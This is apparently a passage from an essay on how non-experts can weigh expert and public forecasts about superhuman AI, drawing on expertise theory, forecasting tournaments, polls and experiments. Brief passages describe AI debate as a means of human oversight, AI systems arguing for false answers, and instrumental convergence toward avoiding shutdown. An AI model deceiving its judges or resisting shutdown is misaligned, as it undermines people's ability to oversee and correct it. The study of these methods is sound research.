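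This method gives a clear answer about climate change but hardly any about superintelligence, because there is no consensus to follow. The first step is also less reliable for AI. Outside scientists can't properly criticise much of the leading research because it takes place inside companies that keep their best evidence secret, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its report. The method works better on narrower questions, such as whether AI systems can prove new theorems.

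### Who studies the argument?

Even experts who think for themselves may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, because people choose what to become experts in. Someone who finds the idea of an intelligence explosion silly is unlikely to spend five years studying it.

Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument and 100 of them immediately find it plausible. Of those 100, 40 study it closely, and 36 of those 40 accept it. Of the other 900, only 10 study it, and 2 of those 10 accept it. A reporter could then truthfully write that 76% of people who have studied the argument accept it (38 of 50). But if all 1,000 had studied it, and each group had accepted it at the same rate as before, the figure would have been only 27%.

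Agreement among people who have studied an argument for superhuman AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because by Barnett's test an outsider could have predicted much of it from their first reactions. Agreement among people who dismissed the argument on first hearing and never returned to it has the same weakness, and they have also thought about it less. The most informative people are those whose conclusion nobody could have predicted, such as a sceptic who was convinced after her employer assigned her to the subject, or an enthusiast who abandoned the argument after studying it.

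Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts shows how hard it is to interpret a split among experts. The respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The questions were about danger, so the clusters don't directly show who expects AI to surpass people. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, many didn't know basic concepts from AI safety research. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off.

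The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these concepts. Learning about the concepts may make people more concerned, in which case the concerned experts deserve more weight. Or people who are already concerned may seek the concepts out, in which case familiarity only indicates which cluster someone belongs to. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Field's short readings didn't shift the experts' views, which counts a little against the first explanation, although a few pages are a weak substitute for years of study.

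Not knowing a term doesn't always matter. An astronomer can reasonably reject astrology without knowing what a "trine" is, because astronomers have good evidence that the planets don't affect people's careers. But skill at building AI systems gives no comparable evidence about what much more capable systems would do. The survey is therefore a reason to ask whether an "AI expert" has worked on the question at hand. It also suggests that a headline count of experts may mostly reflect how many members of each cluster answered.

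### Who gains from being believed?

A novice can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could have arisen without anyone lying, since companies may have sponsored only their most promising drugs or left disappointing results unpublished.

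Leaders of AI companies have an obvious interest in bold claims. Investors will pay more for a company about to build superhuman AI than for one that makes useful office software, and talented engineers would rather work there. Musk's companies include an AI developer, and OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra when its co-founder announced that AGI had arrived. Campaigners and authors who warn about superhuman AI also depend on people believing it is coming.

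Other people gain from dismissing AI. A professional body may want to reassure its members that AI can't replace them. A scholar may have spent a career arguing that machines can't reason, and a critic may have an audience that pays to hear that AI is mostly hype. LeCun has founded a company to develop his preferred alternative to language models, so he too has a financial interest in the answer. A single AI company can gain from both messages by telling investors that its models will soon do everything and telling regulators that they are ordinary software.

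Goldman also warns of biases that affect a whole field, which are harder for outsiders to spot. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may all exaggerate their results to outsiders, in which case their agreement doesn't protect a layperson from being misled. AI research as a whole benefits when people think it is about to transform the world.

A vested interest is a reason to give someone's claim less weight, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a chief executive has a 95% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The announcement is only about 1.2 times as likely if AGI is near, so it should raise someone's belief that AGI is near from 50% to 54%. Suppose the executive says instead that AGI is a long way off. That statement is four times as likely if AGI isn't near (20% against 5%), so it should lower the belief from 50% to 20%.

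Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve special attention. Anthropic, for example, has warned that its own figures for engineers' output almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The same applies when a prominent sceptic admits that a model has done something he had called impossible. This rule can still mislead, because admitting a small fault is a good way to win trust for a large claim.

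Levy objects that in long-running disputes each side accuses the other of bias, and a novice can't tell whose bias is worse. Climate sceptics, for instance, point out that climate scientists need grants. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a side by comparing motives. A layperson may not know whether an executive's shares distort judgement more than a critic's reputation does, but they can still give both people less weight than someone with neither at stake.

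### Eclipses and proofs

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but it is unclear how a novice could check that record if only experts can tell whether a statement is true.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls statements that only experts can check esoteric, and those that anyone can check exoteric. He argues that a statement can change from esoteric to exoteric over time. For example, ordinary people in 2000 could not check the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to check it by looking up. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't, and a novice can discover this without learning any astronomy.

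Some mathematics is nearly as easy to check. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that it always takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. Two mathematicians used a computer to find a counterexample in 1966:

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, as anyone with a calculator can confirm. Finding these numbers took expertise, but checking them takes none.

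Hardly any layperson could follow the famous proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, but a layperson can learn whether they passed a proof checker. Somebody writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests every step against fixed rules of logic, rejecting the proof if it finds a single gap. The rules are the same whether the proof came from a person, an AI system or a company with a financial interest in the result. A layperson could run the program at home without understanding the proof.

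A proof checker can't verify that the formal theorem is the one in the headlines. If someone leaves out a condition or misstates a definition, the program may correctly accept a proof of a less interesting theorem. For example, September's Navier–Stokes proof was about fluids under an outside force, which is a different problem from fluids without one. Specialists have to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

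A layperson still relies on experts here, though much less than usual. In the Yang–Mills case, OpenAI appointed the physicists who affirmed the result. By Goldman's standards, their approval is weaker evidence than approval from mathematicians who work for a rival company or outside the industry. A famous result also attracts many people eager to find a mistake in it. When mathematicians with no stake in a result also accept it, a layperson has better grounds for believing it than for believing almost any other claim about AI.

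These successes settle some disputes. Anyone who said that AI would never do original mathematics was wrong, and a layperson can know this without understanding the mathematics. The successes are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the same generation of models did badly at ordinary office tasks.

They also don't show which experts to believe about general intelligence. Suppose one expert thinks today's methods will lead to AI that surpasses people at everything, while another thinks those methods work well only where a computer can check the answers. Both could have predicted the proofs, so the proofs don't favour either. A better test would be something they disagree about, such as whether a model will be able to choose a good direction for research by the end of 2027. People would also need to agree beforehand on who will judge the result.

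People define "surpassing human intelligence" so differently that the claim that AI has done it may never become as easy to check as the prediction of an eclipse. So laypeople will have to test experts on narrower predictions.

### How track records mislead

A few correct predictions can easily be luck. If 100 commentators each answer five yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin, about three of them will get all five right, and journalists may credit them with foresight. Goldman notes that success is more impressive when there are many possible answers. Someone who guesses among ten equally likely answers to each question has a one-in-100,000 chance of getting all five right.

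In *Track Records*, Huang found that even perfect information about past accuracy can make a community worse at finding the truth. In her computer simulation, scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once per round and updates their beliefs, some with more random error than others. Everyone can see how accurate everyone else's predictions have been. Huang compared a version in which the scientists use only their own tosses with one in which they also move their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records.

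The scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate on average than those who worked alone. In the first few rounds, some scientists had good records by luck, and their mistaken beliefs spread. After that, everyone's beliefs were so similar that later tosses could hardly show who was more accurate. The scientists did much better if they waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. They also improved, but by less, if half of them chose whom to listen to at random instead of by track record.

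A simulation about coins can't show how often this happens in AI research, and Huang's scientists gather their own evidence, which a layperson usually doesn't. But the danger it describes is real. Someone who made one famous correct prediction about language models may attract a large following, and other people's forecasts may then move towards theirs before anyone knows whether the prediction was skill or luck. Waiting for a longer record is the better remedy, but people who have to decide soon about schools or pensions may not have time.

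Predictions also have to concern the question on which the expert is being trusted. Levy compares this with choosing a mechanic. If your new brakes work, you know the mechanic can fit brakes, but not that you needed new ones. Similarly, an engineer who has built an excellent model has shown that he can build models, but not that he knows what they will be able to do in ten years.

### Should we give up on the problem?

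Levy thinks philosophers should stop looking for rules that tell novices which experts to trust. He starts from epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgement in another. A virologist is usually unreliable on economic policy, even though she is intelligent and used to weighing evidence. A novice who uses Goldman's list has to judge whether scientists are relying on one another too much, whether their funding distorts their work and whether their past successes are relevant. Levy argues that these are also questions for experts, and that novices who try to answer them are no more reliable than trespassers.

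Levy accepts that people use the kind of evidence Goldman describes and can gain knowledge by doing so. But he thinks they use it to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor's view of AI, and someone who trusts successful engineers will trust the head of an AI company. Both may carefully check credentials and track records and still reach opposite conclusions. Levy advises people to "trust well", though he admits this may not be very useful advice. He also recommends putting more effort into changing the information around people, so that reliable sources reach more of them than unreliable ones do.

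Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, criticise a related view in Levy's earlier book *Bad Beliefs*, that it is rational to defer to the authorities in one's own group without much questioning. They agree that improving people's sources of information matters more than teaching critical thinking, but argue that somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and that this requires people who question authorities. They also argue that Levy has no good way to distinguish sensible deference from groupthink. In one of his own examples, colonial explorers ignored indigenous people's life-saving advice about food. The explorers relied on other people for much of what they knew, such as how to navigate, but wouldn't learn from outsiders.

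Their criticism applies well to AI, where an online forum of enthusiasts and a newsroom full of sceptics can each have authorities whom nobody in the group questions. But it doesn't answer Levy's main argument in the later paper, that novices lack the knowledge to question authorities well.

A better answer to that argument is that it applies to some disputes more than others. Levy writes mostly about long-running disputes, such as those over climate change and vaccines, and reasons that if a track record could settle one, it probably would have done so already. That is less true of AI, where new results arrive every month and many of the experts' predictions can't be checked yet. A layperson who can't choose between two experts today may have much better evidence in a year. Levy's pessimism is more convincing about the largest claims, such as what would happen after AI surpassed people,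 because nothing in the experts' track records resembles them.

Laypeople also don't have to judge every objection they come across. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) argues that they can often reason that experts would already have dealt with an objection if it were any good. This reasoning works only if the experts are reliable, would notice a good objection, and would change their minds if they had to, and if the news would then reach the public. Someone who trusts the wrong experts can reason in exactly the same way.

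The three conditions are plausible for a famous proof. If a video claims that an AI's proof has an obvious hole, a layperson can safely ignore it unless mathematicians start to say the same, because a real hole would be big news. The conditions are much less plausible for a claim that a company's unreleased model is close to surpassing its own researchers. Outside experts can't find flaws in evidence they haven't seen, so a layperson can learn very little from their silence.

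## How accurate have lay and expert forecasts been?

Early expert predictions about AI have a poor record. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. A layperson who dismissed these predictions at the time would have been right, but perhaps without good reasons.

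In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, the oldest from around 1950. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and the experts' dates were much like those of non-experts. Forecasts of "about twenty years" made in 1965, 1985 and 2005 point to different dates, so most of them must be wrong.

This finding suggests that knowing how to build AI systems gave people little advantage in predicting when human-level AI would arrive. It doesn't show that ordinary people were as good as experts, because the non-experts had published predictions about AI, and many had presumably read the experts' views. Armstrong and Sotala also pointed out that experts develop good judgement when they get quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while Simon had to wait twenty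 years to learn from his prediction about work. Questions that can be answered within two or three years are therefore a better test.

### A forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts across many fields. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the institute reported on the first 38 of the 172 questions.

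Four of the results concerned AI tests and competitions. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Test or competition | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
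| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much more a layperson should now trust the experts about AI. On each question, divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied:

$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

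Someone who had trusted both groups equally would now favour the experts by somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The odds would be 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but language models improved faster than people expected, and this raised all four scores. Together, the results provide little more evidence than a single surprise would.

The experts' record on AI may overstate their forecasting skill, because they did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about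 AI and less accurate about climate technology. Specialists may simply be optimistic about their own technology, and AI happened to advance quickly.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Only about three in a hundred participants would score that low. The gap suggests that a good general education isn't enough to forecast well, but the questions ranged from bioweapons to hydrogen prices, so it doesn't measure how well the public judges AI. It also doesn't show whether these people lacked knowledge, practice with probabilities or the patience to look things up.

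The experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works very well for whether a nuclear weapon will be used next year, but very badly for AI test scores. For AI, a layperson would do better to start from the trend, although choosing which trend to extend still takes judgement.

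Combining people's forecasts helped too. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, enough to move someone from the middle of the group into the top sixth. The reason is easiest to see with an ordinary average. If each person's forecast is off by a shared error $b$ plus a personal error with a spread of $\sigma$, then the average of $n$ people has an expected squared error of

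$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If an AI system will score 80 on a test, and people's guesses centre on 60 with a spread of 20, a typical individual is off by about 28 points and the average of a hundred people by about 20. Averaging removes nearly all the personal error but not the shared error, and in 2022 the forecasters' shared error was to underestimate how fast AI would improve.

Goldman thought that a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. But the most accurate forecasters on the 38 questions didn't agree about the distant future, and the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero. Those beliefs concern catastrophe rather than capability, and only a few of the questions were about AI. Still, a layperson can't yet form a view of the year 2100 by adopting the opinion of the best short-term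 forecasters.

Because people define AGI differently, the organisers asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. Several more years without AGI would therefore be very weak evidence of which group to trust.

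### Were people too slow again?

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Most people who forecast later still underestimated progress, even though they had seen far more of what language models could do.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to collect predictions from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel that August, so he could also score his own forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI researchers had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

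A layperson's forecast would sometimes have been far too low whichever of the panel's groups they believed. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. This was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd found similar errors in other forecasts for the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five, to reach three hours by then, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but it had reached 94% by September.

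The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. Simon's prediction about chess, by contrast, was thirty years too early. Adding a few decades to every AI prediction, as the record of the 1960s might suggest, would have made the researchers' error worse.

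Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". A layperson who follows the two men can reasonably give Schmidt some credit on this subject and Marcus less, although one bold success could be luck.

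Todd attributes some of his errors to a mistake that any careful reader could avoid. He hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, though this pattern can't continue near the top of a test, where scores have to level off. He had in effect expected the next step to go from 10% to 12%, a mistake that resembles exponential growth bias. He also couldn't have calculated in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

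Todd's ranking of the groups deserves less weight than the individual results. The groups didn't all answer the same questions, and company leaders choose what to predict publicly, often in vague terms. He also checked many forecasts before their deadline, which reveals underestimates sooner than overestimates. For example, a forecast that AI will score 30% by December is already too low if AI reaches 50% in September, but if AI is at 20% then, it's too early to call the forecast too high. Early checking can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it could exaggerate how one-sided the errors were.

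Progress was also unusually rapid in this period, so a person who always expects rapid progress would have seemed accurate, just as a person who always expects a recession seems accurate every ten years or so. Most of the forecasters, including Todd, did correctly expect that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders' claims is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18, or one to three times as long. Musk said in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, so the rule would give a date between the end of 2026 and late 2028. Most people would be less generous to him, and the rule probably doesn't support that estimate. The rule comes from a short period and from claims about the near future, and Musk had already missed an earlier date for the same event.

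Most people would probably be reluctant to believe AI company leaders' predictions, even with an allowance for delays. In September, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in these leaders, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People may have good reasons for distrust that are unrelated to forecasting, such as how the leaders treat workers or customers. But someone who ignored everything these leaders predicted about AI's abilities over the past 18 months would have been less accurate than someone who believed them and allowed for delays.

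### People who follow AI closely

Another group forecast AI test scores much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
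|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(OpenAI announced much better scores on some of these tests soon afterwards, including 24% on FrontierMath, so many respondents had a higher starting point than the table suggests.)

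The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and RE-Bench but 20 points too low for Cybench. Some who explained their Cybench forecasts cited the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers invites scrutiny.

These forecasters were not typical members of the public. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half of all the forecasters expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Like Todd's company leaders, they benefited from expecting fast progress at a time when progress was fast. But 27% reported no experience in the field, which at least suggests that interested laypeople can take part credibly in this kind of forecasting. The median covers all the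 forecasters, so it doesn't show how well that 27% did.

Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about the tests than those who expected them later. People who think human-level AI is decades away may still expect models to score very well on every existing test, because they believe the tests leave out most of what people do at work. So accurately forecasting FrontierMath scores doesn't qualify anyone to say when AI will surpass people in general.

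The same respondents were worse at predicting outcomes outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

### Worry, belief and forecast

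Most members of the public have never made a forecast about AI that anyone could score. We have opinion polls instead, but these often measure beliefs or worries. A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, whereas a belief may include neither a probability nor a date. People can also worry about something they don't expect to happen, as when they insure their houses against fire.

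In a September 2026 poll for CNN, SSRS asked Americans about the possibility that AI could eventually surpass human intelligence. Nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). Kim (2026), writing for the South Korean site iNews24, gives the figures as 88% concerned and 12% excited among 1,206 adults. These figures don't show how many Americans expect this to happen, because someone who thought it had a 5% chance and someone who was certain of it could both say the possibility concerned them.

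The 88% also depends on which answers people could choose. The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people with mixed feelings. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life and let them answer that they were equally concerned and excited. 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. Without the people in the middle, the concerned make up 85% of the rest (52 of 61), so offering a middle answer can by itself reduce a large majority to a slim one. The two polls asked about different things, so the match between this 85% and CNN's 88% may be partly a coincidence.

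A YouGov poll for Yahoo in October 2025 asked 1,770 American adults what they believed about AI's future. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "will never surpass human intelligence". A year later, an even larger majority was worried by the thought of AI surpassing people. The two results are compatible, and people may not have changed their minds between the polls.

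The 61% figure isn't very reliable. The statement combines an easy claim, that AI will continue to improve, with a very strong one about what will never happen, and some people may have agreed because of the first. If the headline of Android Central's article is right, more than half of the same sample also thought AI would probably destroy humanity. Since 61% and 50% add up to 111%, at least 11% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. Those answers are consistent, because an AI less intelligent than people could still destroy them, but it's more likely that some respondents agreed with whatever sounded plausible.

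| Poll | Subject | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, September 2026 | AI surpassing human intelligence | Worry | 88% more concerned than excited |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | AI threatening human survival | Worry | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Pew, June 2026 | More AI in daily life | Worry, with a middle option | 52% more concerned than excited |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI improving but never surpassing people | Belief without a date | 61% thought it likely |
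| Anthropic, August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | Belief with a date | 39% expected it by 2030 |

The public can be more worried than experts about AI's effects while expecting some kinds of AI to spread more slowly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of experts. But experts predict that 30% of American adults will use an AI companion every day by 2040, while the public predicts 20%. Someone who asked only about jobs would conclude that the public believed more strongly in AI's power than experts did.

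Polls can also ask people to forecast something that has already happened. On 21 November 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't (*Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems*, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude had resolved the Riemann hypothesis the day before. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, and AI had already solved dozens of other open problems. Anyone who answered "no" to YouGov was therefore wrong about what AI could already do. Asking whether AI *has* solved such problems would measure what people know, which may be more urgent to find out for many voters and officials.

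### The gap between insiders and the public

In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic asked American adults and its own staff when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not any company chose to use it. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

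The gap was just as wide when people considered their own jobs. More than half of the staff thought AI could take over at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of American workers. On average, employed Americans expected AI to be able to do 28% of their working hours, while staff expected 75%, according to a summary on the Korean programmers' forum PyTorchKR (2026).

Yet the public and insiders largely agreed about what AI can do today, so their disagreement is mostly about the speed of change. This agreement is surprising, given how differently people judge AI from their own experience of it. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and by a similar amount. The public apparently reasons about the effects of AI's future abilities much as insiders do, but expects AI to be less capable.

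Some of the difference comes from the survey's design. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those people from the percentages. Including them lowers the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. Elon University's *Poll* found in July 2025 that the public is more likely than experts to say they don't know how AI will affect people. "I don't know" is often the most sensible answer, and excluding it makes the public look more decided than it is.

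The 39% is also a share of people, not a probability. Suppose that people choose a date by 2030 only if they think the discovery is at least 50% likely by then. If everyone who chose one thought it was exactly 50% likely and everyone else was certain it wouldn't happen by then, the average probability would be 0.39 × 0.5, or about 20%. If those who chose one were certain and everyone else thought it was just under 50% likely, the average would be 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.5, or about 70%. Americans' average forecast could be anywhere in between. Asking for percentages in the survey would remove the ambiguity and let researchers score the public's answers in 2030.

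Nobody can yet say which group is right. Anthropic's staff have seen stronger models than the public has and use AI all day, which is a reason to take their expectations seriously. But they also chose to work at an AI company, have a financial interest in its success and hear one another's opinions, so the views of 1,334 employees are much weaker evidence than 1,334 independent judgements. People who expected fast progress have been more accurate over the past two years, but forecasts since 1957 give reason to be careful with dates from people who are excited about their own work.

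The public's view may already be shifting. PyTorchKR reports that when the pollsters repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and released GPT-6 Astra. Two surveys can't show that the news caused the change, but a five-point rise in a month is more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. If people did respond to the news, their views moved in a sensible direction, but only modestly given that most researchers in the field hadn't expected AI to solve the problem for decades.

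## Does organised help improve lay judgement?

The people in these polls answered alone and without seeing any evidence. Jurors, by contrast, hear both sides, see the exhibits and talk to one another before they reach a verdict. Researchers have tested versions of each of these aids on laypeople, and some of them work, though almost always on questions that already have an answer.

### Showing people how strong the evidence is

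The easiest kind of help to provide is a short summary of a finding with a note on how good the evidence is. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict which of 27 well-known social-science findings had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. Participants were right 59% of the time when they read only a description, and 67% of the time when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

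Tossing a coin would get 13 or 14 of the 27 right on average. An accuracy of 59% is about 16 correct answers and 67% is about 18, so the note on the evidence added roughly two.

That part of the result probably also applies to news about what AI has already done. A story about a new record could include the number of attempts the model had, and a story about faster research at Anthropic could include METR's estimates, which ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Nobody seems to have tested whether such notes help readers judge AI news.

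The 59% is less likely to carry over to AI. Social-science findings are about people, whom everyone has spent a lifetime watching, so laypeople have some basis for judging what is plausible. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, the researchers concluded that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to hold up. Anyone who had applied that rule to AI in 2026 would have rejected this year's mathematical proofs, which were extremely counterintuitive. A note on the evidence can describe how precisely METR measured the time horizon in November, but it can't settle a forecast, such as whether the horizon will keep doubling.

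### Two sides and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person picks the winner. They hoped that a false story would be harder to defend than to expose. Since the judge is a non-expert, experiments on debate also test lay judgement.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AI models debate questions about science-fiction stories before human judges who could not read the stories. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both could quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help and 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half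 the time.

The judges also had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their answers to about two-thirds of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. But they were not typical members of the public, because the researchers had trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their answers well.

Stories have no political side, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, and both groups gained seven points. A single adviser left accuracy almost unchanged, at 60%. Judges with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 23% of sessions with a single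 adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest and largest of these experiments. It used topics that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser.

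About half of the 16-point rise after debate may have nothing to do with the arguments, because a group that starts at 41% would climb to about 50% if everyone guessed again. The final scores correspond to correct answers from 53 of 92 people after a debate and 39 of 80 after a single adviser, and chance would produce a gap that big about one time in four.

| Study | What the debaters had to cite | Right after one adviser | Right after a debate |
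|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotes from the story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Their own knowledge | 49% | 58% |

In each study, judges were nine or ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. That consistency makes the advantage more believable than any one study could. But accuracy after a debate was lower in studies where the debaters had less solid material to cite, falling from 88% to 58%. The models, judges and questions also differed between studies, so the table can't show that the material caused the drop.

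Combining people's answers improved accuracy more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups who had read a debate, the majority was right 63% of the time, or 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more. In another condition, judges discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 62%. This fits the finding that averaging forecasts improves accuracy without discussion.

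### Why forecasts are harder

In all three studies, the right answer existed before the debate began, and the debater defending it had facts to point to. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right. In a debate about the year 2035, both sides can invent such stories.

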